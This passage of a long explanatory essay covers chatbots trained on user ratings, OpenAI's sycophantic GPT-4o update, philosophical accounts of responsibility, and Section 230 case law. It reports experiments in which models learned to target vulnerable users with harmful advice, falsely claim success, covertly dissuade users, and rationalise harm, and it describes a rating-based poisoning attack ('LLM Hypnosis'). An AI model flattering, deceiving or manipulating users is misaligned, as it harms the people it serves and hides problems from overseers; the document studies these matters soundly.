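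The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They also had another model filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped claiming false successes and instead learned to talk people out of booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed the worst conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones.

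Standard tests gave little warning. After training on user ratings, the chatbot's scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were often unchanged, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, they did not differ from the original model's. Adding safety examples even improved the scores, but the harmful behaviour persisted. Asking the chatbot for its reasons would not have helped much either, because when researchers had it write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

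Simulated users can't show how often any of this would happen with real ones. Williams and colleagues designed the feedback to reward harmful replies, and they acknowledge that some details, such as risky choices that reliably turn out well, are unrealistic. Every simulated conversation also got a rating, whereas real users seldom give feedback, so a real developer would have far less data on a 2% minority. Except in the tests of remedies, the chatbot was trained only to maximise user ratings, without separate rewards for accuracy or safety like those OpenAI and Meta use.

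Williams and colleagues reply that the result matters as long as a small fraction of real users would reward harmful behaviour, and it is hard to deny that some would. The experiments are good evidence that a model can learn during training to identify such users and that ordinary tests can miss this, but they are weak evidence of how bad a commercial chatbot would become.

### How OpenAI came to release a flattering model

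OpenAI unintentionally tested these mechanisms on the public with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Its post-mortem describes the main decisions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, adds much more detail about what happened inside the company.

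In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial among its researchers. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. A spokesperson told the reporters that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

OpenAI's next decision was to add, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The blogger Simon Willison was surprised that the company, which had collected these ratings for years, seemed to be using them this way for the first time. But GPT-4o had probably already been trained on another user signal. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, by ziyunli, excerpts a news report that attributes much of the model's popularity to training on head-to-head comparisons,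 which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. According to the report, engineers continued to rely on such signals in later updates, although some staff had warned against overusing them.

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial alone but may together have tipped the model into sycophancy. The company believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more bluntly that the teams that investigated found they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't identify the primary signal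 or give the weights, so outsiders can't check either account.

OpenAI also had to choose what to test before release. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, so a model that was too agreeable with well-meaning users could pass them all.

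Engineers made many candidate versions, narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on a small share of users. A version known internally as HH was the clear winner. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. If so, users in the trial behaved much as Cheng and colleagues' participants later said they would.

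The staff who tried HH by hand were less happy with it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to prolong conversations and too effusive in its validation, and that members set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and some testers worried more about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. The difference matters because managers have much less warning of a problem if testers report only a vague unease than if they name the defect.

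OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a popular update because a few expert testers had doubts. It released the update, citing positive signals from users. The testers suspected that the model flattered people, and people like flattery, so good A/B results would be expected even if the testers were right. Relying on user data is defensible in general, since a company that let every hunch override its data would release very little, but these data could not settle the testers' doubt. Willison thought the biggest mistake was putting the test results above the testers' judgement. OpenAI itself called the launch "the wrong call" and wrote that, while user feedback is critical to its decisions, it is "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly."

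The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about the model's flattery. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and got the reply that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April, it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

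The version OpenAI restored, an update from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored one. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have sacrificed gains in maths, science and coding. That decision is harder to excuse than the launch of HH, when OpenAI misread its evidence, because this time the company knew about the sycophancy and accepted it.

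### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI published two explanations within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Willison found it thin but welcomed the second, a longer post-mortem, which he compared to a good engineering report on a service failure.

The post-mortem's promises are mostly about testing and release. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, consider an optional trial phase for volunteers, give more weight to hands-on testing and publish the known limitations of each update. It also promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. The list includes no promise to stop training on thumbs-ups or to limit their weight. The only commitment about feedback in training is the earlier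 one to favour long-term satisfaction, and its value depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. At Meta, "long-term satisfaction" meant that users were still active a week or two later, which is also true of people who have become dependent on a chatbot.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, a children's safety group, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models that October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises, but improved less in its responses to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

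These results are weak evidence of whether OpenAI now lets its testers stop a popular release. Outsiders would normally find out only if the company or its employees described a blocked launch. Meanwhile, commercial pressure increased. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Although a usage target is not a reward signal, it gives managers a reason to prefer whichever candidate model brings people back, as HH did.

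Some users wanted the old manner back. When OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day (Fortune, 2026). Some of them complained that the newer model's guardrails discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with the old one. Their complaints show that a trait can be harmful on average and still matter a great deal to the people who like it.

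### What OpenAI could have foreseen

Most accounts of blame ask whether the developer could have known what would happen. By April 2025, researchers had published a good deal about what training on human approval can do. The following list draws on Hill and Valentino-DeVries and on the work that Williams and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues cite:

- 2021: a researcher warned of "sycophant models" that would pursue human approval at the expense of everything else.
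- 2022: Perez and colleagues showed that language models tend to repeat users' views back to them. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had a test for sycophancy that year.
- February 2023: Jacob Steinhardt, in an essay on emergent deception, argued that training on human feedback gives AI systems an incentive to deceive the people who provide it.
- March 2023: Irvine and colleagues, at the chatbot company Chai Research, described rewarding chatbots for engagement with millions of users. The same month, Vice reported that a man had died by suicide after talking with a chatbot on the company's platform.
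- October 2023: Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness.
- September 2024: Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead the people who check their answers.
- Late 2024: Williams and colleagues published their experiments on thumbs-up training and advised against optimising for user feedback.

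OpenAI also had its own warnings. In 2020, its policy researchers studied Replika, a companion app that ran on the company's language model, and found users who said they depended on their chatbots to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, one of those researchers, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although people who were already struggling may have used it more.

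So OpenAI could foresee the kind of trait. It had told its models not to flatter people, so the possibility had occurred to it. In its defence, it could know that sycophancy was possible without knowing that a particular update had it. Each change looked good separately, nobody had published a way to calculate their combined effect, and a company can't test for every conceivable flaw. But sycophancy was the best-documented side effect of the ingredient OpenAI was adding, and a test would have cost little compared with the update itself. Some AI experts told the reporters they were astounded that OpenAI did not already have one.

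How foreseeable the harm looks depends on how narrowly one describes it. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. In one case, the chatbot told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that conversation, but it was much easier to predict that a chatbot trained to please might validate a vulnerable user's dangerous beliefs. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so even an effect on one in 100,000 would have reached 5,000 people.

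Foreseeing a harm does not prove that it happened. The Times's cases are those its reporters could find, so they do not measure how often such harm occurs, and some of these people might have fallen ill without a chatbot. HH was available for only a few days, while the cases span months and several versions of the model. Anyone who blames the April update for a particular injury, rather than GPT-4o's sycophancy in general, would need to show that the injured person was using that version. Several families have sued OpenAI over deaths, and the courts will have to decide causation case by case.

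Cheng and colleagues found that flattery makes ordinary people a little surer of themselves and a little less willing to apologise. This harm was less predictable in April 2025, because their first results did not appear until that October. A developer could have suspected that flattery was bad for people in general, but most of the evidence at the time concerned false answers or users who were already vulnerable.

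Developers can struggle to foresee even what kind of trait will emerge. Han and colleagues could have guessed that a chatbot trained on heart reactions would learn some easy way to earn them, but they would have needed unusual luck to guess that it would do so by saying goodbye. For traits like that, it makes more sense to ask how hard the developer looked for surprises before release than whether it predicted them. Sycophancy is now foreseeable, because any developer that adds a thumbs-up reward can read OpenAI's account of what happened when it added one.

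## Whether anyone is responsible when many people shape a system

A company can foresee a trait such as sycophancy even if no one person in it is clearly to blame. Philosophers have two well-known arguments for why no one might be responsible in cases like this. The problem of many hands arises when many people contribute to an outcome, and the responsibility gap arises when a machine's makers cannot predict what it will learn. Both seem to apply to a chatbot trained on its users' reactions.

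### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that moral responsibility for government decisions is hard to ascribe to any official because so many contribute in so many ways. He applies the usual conditions for blame, which are that a person helped to cause the outcome and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Almost everyone in a large organisation can say that the same thing would have happened without them, that they did not know what their colleagues were doing, or that they had no real choice, and if all these excuses are valid, nobody is responsible.

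Blaming only the organisation doesn't solve the problem. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson accepts legal and financial penalties for organisations, but objects that blaming them alone treats every member as equally guilty or equally innocent. He prefers to examine individual members' excuses, and thinks many of them fail.

The excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" cannot clear one person without also clearing the person who would have stepped in, and so on until nobody is left to hold responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome without any other act sufficient to produce it. A company that says it trains on user signals because its rivals do is making a version of the same excuse, and every rival could make it too.

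Ignorance is a better excuse, but only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. According to Thompson, an executive is responsible for a subordinate's mistake if the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even without foreseeing that particular one. Such mistakes are likely when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly.

Whether anyone is responsible also depends on how one describes the outcome. After an oil spill, it may be impossible to name anyone who caused all the environmental damage, but possible to name the people who skipped the usual drilling precautions. Similarly, no single person made GPT-4o flattering, but some people at OpenAI had the authority to require a sycophancy test before release. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, also think it too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in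 principle whenever people act together.

Thompson concedes that this approach has a limit, because the faults of all the individuals may add up to less than the harm. He therefore also holds responsible the people who could have changed a flawed organisation and did not. He would give named overseers the duty to monitor the organisation's structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame for future failures. Overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because the people who know a company best usually depend on it.

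### Many hands in machine learning

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996 and later co-wrote an update of her argument for machine learning, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022). The paper quotes her observation that the most obvious causes of a mishap often "do not converge with its locus of decision making". Separate teams write parts of a program, the program relies on other people's software, and the hardware may be at fault too. Machine learning adds groups who may define the task, gather the data, train the model and monitor it after release.

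Training on user signals lets a vast number of people influence a system, but a few people still make the main decisions. Meta's three chatbots differed only in the weight given to hearts, so comparing them shows what that reward did, even though nobody could say which of about 100,000 hearted replies taught the chatbot to say goodbye. Cooper and colleagues make a similar point about harms that pass through ready-made models, which they call "an addressable technical challenge". Outsiders can't make such comparisons without access, but the company can provide it.

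Nissenbaum also warned that developers excuse errors by treating them as inevitable "bugs". Cooper and colleagues reply that what counts as inevitable changes over time, because new tools and norms can turn an unavoidable error into a negligent one. The same can happen with emergent traits such as sycophancy. Before anyone knew how to test for it, a developer could plausibly have called it an unavoidable side effect of training. Once an easy test exists, a developer that doesn't run it has a much weaker excuse.

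People can also use a known error rate as an excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour-detection system that is 94% accurate, as its engineers promised. The engineers could dismiss every missed tumour as part of the expected 6%, even though people decided that this rate was acceptable. A developer that measures how often its chatbot endorses false beliefs, and releases it anyway, has likewise decided to accept that rate. The decision may be reasonable, but somebody should be able to give the reasons for it.

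### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, a computer programmer who became a philosopher, made a more radical argument about machines that learn. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they have control over it, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for the results as long as it works as specified. If it doesn't, the manufacturer answers for them.
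3. A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
4. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control for others to hold them responsible justly.

Matthias thinks it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines, so it must face the gap.

One of Matthias's examples is close to training on aggregated user behaviour. The lifts in a tall office building learn from their users' movements and adjust to reduce waiting times. One day, a lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lifts will eventually reach the shortest possible waiting time overall, but it could not have predicted this delay. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust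 to hold the manufacturer responsible for it.

In a footnote, he adds that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning in the manual. He sets this aside as "a different point", partly because there may have been no safer system to sell. For a chatbot, the manufacturer's responsibility is close to the main point, because people who blame OpenAI for GPT-4o's flattery mostly object to how the company trained, tested and released the model, and it had alternatives at each step.

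Another of Matthias's examples weakens his case. A system for diagnosing lung cancer learns to recognise diseased cells, and its designers make it err towards false alarms because missing a cancer is worse. Matthias argues that the programmer is not to blame for a false alarm if everyone knew the system's limits. But the example also shows that the designers of a learning system can control which kind of mistake it tends to make without controlling any single diagnosis.

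According to The Irish Times (2023), Matthias thinks closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### What a developer controls

Meta's experiment suggests that a developer can control how strong a trait becomes, and can often prevent one that it is looking for. The chatbot said goodbye more often as the weight on hearts rose, so Han and colleagues could have reduced the habit by lowering the weight. They also knew that chatbots in training often learn to write longer or shorter replies because length happens to affect the score, so they made sure that their reward model's scores depended little on length. Average length then fell by only 2% in the aggressive version and rose by only 1% in the moderate one.

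They took no similar precaution against goodbyes, which were harder to foresee, but inspecting the reward model's highest-scoring replies could have warned them. Whether a developer could have known about a trait therefore depends partly on where it looked.

A developer also has more time to inspect its system than the lift manufacturer does. Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that learn while in use, such as a recommender system that constantly updates itself from clicks, because nobody checks each change before it takes effect. Meta instead collected hearts, trained each chatbot for one or two days and then tested it. A model trained this way stays fixed until the next round of training, so the developer can examine it before release and withdraw it afterwards.

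Developers do not fully understand what they have made. Han and colleagues relied on reading replies and on software that measures how positive a text is. They acknowledge that this approach does not scale and misses finer changes. In the same passage, they remark that the reward signal is "defined by users, not by researchers". Users who press hearts follow no written guidelines that could help a researcher explain an odd behaviour, so the researcher has to guess what they liked.

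The remark is a fair excuse for failing to predict a particular trait or needing time to explain it, but not for using the signal carelessly. A developer who knows that a reward is hard to interpret has a reason to give it less weight or test the model for longer. Under Thompson's standard, ignorance is no defence if the developer could have removed it by taking more care.

The developer usually lacks control over the details of a trait but has considerable control over how likely the model is to acquire that kind of trait. Matthias's argument may excuse OpenAI for the exact words in which GPT-4o praised a bad idea, but it does much less to excuse the flattery itself, which OpenAI could have measured and reduced.

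### More than one gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias identified only one of several problems. His is the culpability gap, in which a harm occurs and nobody is legitimately to blame. They distinguish it from three others:

- In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their reasons and actions to one another, as when a doctor can't tell a patient why an AI system suggested a diagnosis.
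- In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation for decisions by public agencies.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use a system are not aware enough, able enough or motivated enough to prevent it from doing harm.

Public accountability in this sense matters less for a company's chatbot than for a system that a government uses. The other gaps can exist even when somebody is to blame. At OpenAI, some testers could say only that the new model "felt" slightly off, which made the problem harder to discuss before release. This resembles a moral accountability gap, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think can arise among engineers who don't systematically discuss what their work is for. Their example of an active responsibility gap is engineers or managers who see only a system's technical benefits. A team that judges its work mainly by hearts or return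 visits could easily make the same mistake.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps in blame long before learning machines did. They call Matthias a fatalist for treating the problem as new and intractable. But they also criticise people who deny that AI makes the problem worse, and those who expect one technical or legal fix to solve it. They argue that people who can routinely escape blame have less reason to be careful, and that victims are then less likely to receive compensation.

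They propose "meaningful human control", which means designing systems, including the people and institutions around them, to respond to the relevant human reasons and capacities. For a chatbot trained on users' heart reactions, it is hard to say which reasons are relevant. A model that flatters people is responding to something they like, so the proposal needs an account of when users' reactions should count.

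### Whether users authorised the result

Users have some causal responsibility, because a reward based on heart reactions depends on users giving them. Cooper and colleagues warn, however, that once users help build a system, blame can shift to the users it harmed. Whether that is fair depends on what users agreed to.

People authorise a result only if they know roughly what they are agreeing to and can refuse it. Voters know that they are voting and can usually find out what the candidates propose. Someone who presses the heart button on a chatbot's reply is reacting to that one reply, and may not know that the company will use the reaction in training. Terms of service may mention such uses, but users who let a company use their data have not thereby approved whatever behaviour results.

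Even a well-informed user would be judging a single reply rather than the chatbot's overall policy. For example, a chatbot might warmly encourage a nervous student the night before an exam, when it is too late for criticism to help. The student is right to press the heart button. But thousands of equally sensible reactions could still produce a chatbot that encourages everyone, including people who are about to make a serious mistake. No user approved that policy. It resulted from the developer's decision to combine users' reactions.

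Each user's contribution is also tiny. A single heart was one of about 100,000 in Meta's training set, and removing it would almost certainly have made no noticeable difference. But ordinary users are blameless mainly because they neither know nor intend that their hearts will make a chatbot flatter other people. Someone who knowingly joins many others in doing harm can deserve blame even for a very small contribution.

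### The defence that people get what they want

Developers can make a more ambitious defence by denying that anything has gone wrong. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for the idea that people's choices show what they want. On this argument, if users prefer an agreeable chatbot and keep coming back to it, the developer has served them well, and critics who want a sterner one are imposing their own tastes. Han and colleagues take a milder version of this view when they describe users as "the people who matter most".

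This defence has some force, because many adults know that a chatbot is flattering them and enjoy it anyway. For *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2026), Shi, Xiao and colleagues interviewed 34 people about "dark patterns" in chatbots, which are manipulative or deceptive behaviours, whether intended or not. Participants compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one in each of 11 scenarios, and they preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 cases where they had recognised the manipulation. The total of 310 is inconsistent with the paper's average per person, which implies about 255 cases, but the share is about a fifth either way. One participant described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

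*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the main theoretical reply. It models a person with inconsistent preferences, whose impulses often determine what they do next, but who also has considered views about what is worth their time. The platform in the model wants to make users happy but can observe only their engagement. The paper shows that higher engagement can make users better or worse off, depending on how the content has changed.

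Suppose one change to a video app adds ten minutes a day of videos that a user is glad to have watched, and another adds ten minutes that the user regrets. An A/B test that measures viewing time would give both changes the same score. More data of the same kind would make the measurement more precise without showing which change was good for the user. The developer would need other evidence, such as users' later answers about whether the time was well spent.

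Preferences can change quickly. One of Shi and colleagues' participants read a scenario in which a chatbot praises a user for giving up their medication. The participant found the reply "heart-warming", but felt "deceived by the first answer" after reading a more careful alternative. A user of a real chatbot usually sees only one reply, and might well have pressed thumbs-up. The developer would then have recorded a preference that would change once the user saw a better reply.

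If people's clicks conflict with their later judgements, a developer that says "we give people what they want" needs more than engagement data to support that claim. This holds even though surveys are also only proxies for what people want, as a defender of revealed preference can point out. People may tell a researcher that they want honest criticism because it sounds admirable, and then avoid it, so there is no obvious reason to always trust considered answers over impulses.

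### Users who manipulate feedback

A few users try to influence training on purpose, and their responsibility is very different. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues showed experimentally that a single user could change what a language model told other people, using only prompts and ratings. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a normal reply and a "poisoned" one, such as a made-up fact, then upvotes the poisoned reply or downvotes the normal one. After training on these ratings, the model became more likely to give poisoned replies even to users who had not asked for them. The researchers used the method to insert false facts, fake financial news and insecure code.

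Such an attacker meets both of Thompson's conditions because they helped to cause the result and did so knowingly and freely. The attacker's share of the ratings may be tiny, but the attacker concentrates those ratings on a single unusual claim, where few others offset them. Thousands of ordinary users who like friendly replies have no such plan, so it would be unfair to treat them like the attacker.

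The attacker's guilt does not clear the developer, because several people can be fully to blame for the same harm. Han and colleagues knew that feedback was "occasionally adversarial", but they left adversarial examples in the training data, partly because heavy filtering might have introduced other biases. That worry was reasonable, but a developer that knows some users will try to distort the signal can't treat a successful attempt as a complete surprise.

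### Whom users blame

Shi and colleagues also asked participants who was responsible for the manipulation, and the answers depended heavily on the scenario. When a chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor, 22 of the 34 participants blamed the company, eight the model, two the user and two nobody. When a chatbot gave academic references it had apparently made up, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. Some participants thought a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area".

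Participants tended to blame the company for replies that looked designed, and the model for those that looked like malfunctions. The sample was small and mostly young, so the proportions are only suggestive. If this pattern holds more widely, people will blame companies less for emergent traits than for deliberate ones, even when the companies could have prevented both. Yet blaming the model leaves nobody to answer for the harm. Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming a bullet, which helps to cause a death but has no intentions.

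In the flattery scenario, six participants blamed the user. One explained that users "just blindly trust" the chatbot, which is a complaint about believing flattery. A person can be careless in this way without having helped to train the model to flatter.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) is a larger study of what people say without an interviewer. It covers 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments that 54,014 users wrote on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT between July and December 2025. The researchers searched with 73 keywords related to sycophancy and used word lists to estimate how common each theme was, so their percentages are rough. About 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 10% expressed positive ones.

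Some users blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, but this explanation appeared in only about 0.05% of the discussion (roughly 70 posts and comments). Others thought users were responsible. One wrote that "we all shape the behavior of ChatGPT" and admitted to liking a lot of affirmation. The researchers paraphrased such comments to protect people's identities, and they give no percentage for this view.

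Noshin and colleagues report that many users saw sycophancy as a deliberate business decision to keep people engaged. For GPT-4o, those users were probably wrong about OpenAI's intention, since the company's guidelines discouraged flattery, but closer to right about its incentives. One user also pointed to an earlier system prompt in which OpenAI told GPT-4o to "match the user's vibe". If that instruction contributed to the flattery, part of the trait came from something a person at OpenAI wrote rather than from training.

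## Immunity for recommendations under Section 230 and free speech law

In the United States, a company can be at fault for what its system does to people and still never face a trial, because online services have two defences that can end a lawsuit before anyone examines how they chose their training objectives. Section 230, a 1996 law, shields them from liability for information that other people provide. The First Amendment protects their own speech. Companies that run recommender systems therefore have reason to describe the same feed as other people's speech when they invoke Section 230 and as their own when they invoke the First Amendment.

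### What Section 230 protects

Congress passed Section 230 in response to two cases about early online services. Judge Matey recounts them in a separate opinion in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc* (2024), a ruling by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a child's death. Under defamation law, a publisher, such as a newspaper, was liable for a defamatory statement it repeated, even if it didn't know the statement was defamatory. A distributor, such as a bookshop, was liable only if it knew or had reason to know. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe as a distributor because it did not review its users' posts. In 1995 a New York judge treated Prodigy as a publisher, and therefore liable for defamatory posts it left up, because it screened posts to keep its service suitable for families.

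Section 230 reversed that result by barring courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". Congress defined a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A separate clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 covers a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content. It also held that the law blocks distributor liability, so a service could keep its immunity even if it knew that a post was harmful. Almost all other courts adopted this reading.

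Many courts now use a three-part test, according to McBrien (2024) in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group. Under this test, the judge must dismiss a claim, however badly the company behaved, if the defendant is an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher, and someone else developed the content.

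The regional federal appeals courts, called circuits, are not bound by one another's rulings, but before 2024 they largely agreed about recommendations. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit held that arranging and displaying other people's content with algorithms did not make Facebook its creator or developer, even if users had not looked for that content. The same year, the Ninth Circuit held in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* that recommendations and notifications "are not content in and of themselves". On this view, Facebook was only arranging posts when it gave a significant comment 30 times the weight of a like.

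In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the Supreme Court agreed to examine whether and how Section 230 applied to targeted recommendations of third-party content, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *A No-Decision Decision*. In May 2023 the Court ruled in a companion case brought against Twitter that similar claims failed under anti-terrorism law. It then declined to apply Section 230 to the *Gonzalez* complaint, which, in words Reason quotes, seemed to state "little, if any, plausible claim for relief". This left the older rulings in place without endorsing them.

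### When a feed is the company's own expression

A year later, the Supreme Court discussed feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), which did not concern Section 230. Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large platforms moderate posts. The Texas law, for instance, barred them from removing or demoting a post because of its viewpoint. The Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws might apply to. But the majority also explained why Texas was unlikely to succeed in applying its law to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

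Its reasoning rests on older cases about newspapers and parades. Editors express something when they choose which opinion pieces to print, even if other people wrote them all, and so do organisers when they decide which groups may march. The Court held that choosing and arranging other people's speech is "expressive activity of its own". Facebook and YouTube have written guidelines on what they disfavour, such as posts that glorify violence or advise phony treatments for diseases, and they write algorithms to apply those guidelines.

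In a footnote, the Court said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and give people what they appear to want "without any regard to independent content standards". It said the guidelines at Facebook and YouTube contain many "user-agnostic judgments" about which speech is not worth promoting, and that those judgments show up in the feeds.

Justice Barrett developed the point in a separate opinion. If people decide to remove posts on some topic and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their choice. An algorithm that simply shows users whatever it predicts they will like might be different. She also asked what would follow if a platform's owners told an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let it decide what counted. She wrote that technology may "attenuate the connection" between a platform's actions and the choices of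 human beings, who hold the right to speak. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*, three other justices raised similar doubts.

If a company defends itself by saying that nobody chose an emergent trait of its system, it weakens any claim that the trait expresses the company's views.

### A child's death and TikTok's feed

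Eight weeks after *Moody*, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, applied that decision to Section 230 in *Anderson*. TikTok's "For You Page", a feed of recommended videos, had shown ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a "Blackout Challenge" video, which encouraged viewers to choke themselves until they passed out. She tried it and died, and her mother sued.

Her mother sued for negligence and strict product liability. She alleged that TikTok knew the challenge was spreading, that its algorithm was feeding the videos to children, and that several children had already died. No court had tested these allegations. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case at the outset, the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether the law would allow the claim.

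The lower court dismissed the case under Section 230. The Third Circuit revived it in August 2024, reasoning as follows:

1. Section 230 protects a service only from claims about other people's speech, not its own.
2. Under *Moody*, a platform that compiles other people's posts through an expressive algorithm is engaged in its own expression.
3. It "follows" that the compilation is also the platform's own speech for the purposes of Section 230.
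4. The mother's claims concern TikTok's recommendation of the video, which is TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 does not bar them.

TikTok conceded that the algorithm described in the complaint was "indistinguishable" from those in *Moody* and did not respond solely to users' online behaviour. According to the complaint, the feed also drew on users' age, other demographics and metadata. Because of TikTok's concession, the court did not have to decide whether other kinds of algorithm are expressive.

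The court also left open what would have happened if Nylah had searched for the video. TikTok might then look more like "a repository of third-party content" than a promoter of it. The ruling depends on TikTok having shown the video to a child who had not asked for it.

Judge Matey reached much the same result without relying on *Moody*. In his view, Congress used "publisher" in 1996 in the same sense as the two early cases, so Section 230 protects a service that merely hosts a harmful video but not one that keeps distributing it after learning of the harm. He considered targeted recommendations TikTok's own conduct, which Section 230 does not cover. He also warned against mixing the constitutional and statutory meanings of "speech".

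Matey's reading would make immunity depend partly on what a company knew. That fits the usual conditions for blame better than the majority's approach, because a company with evidence of harm in its own files could no longer rely on immunity. But it might also discourage companies from looking for such evidence. Neither opinion found TikTok liable; they only allowed most of the lawsuit to continue.

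### Objections to the ruling

Law professor Eric Goldman criticized the decision in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, a post on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog. He argues that every service curates, since even showing the newest posts first is an editorial choice. If curation turns other people's posts into the service's own speech, no service has third-party content for Section 230 to protect. He also points out that the *Moody* majority never mentioned Section 230, and that the Third Circuit departed from at least seven other circuits.

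This goes a little too far. The Third Circuit did not say that TikTok was liable for hosting the video, and the mother's lawyers accepted that Section 230 may well protect TikTok from that claim. But Goldman is right about the practical effect. Every service has to put posts in some order, so a competent lawyer can usually describe a complaint about a post as one about its placement.

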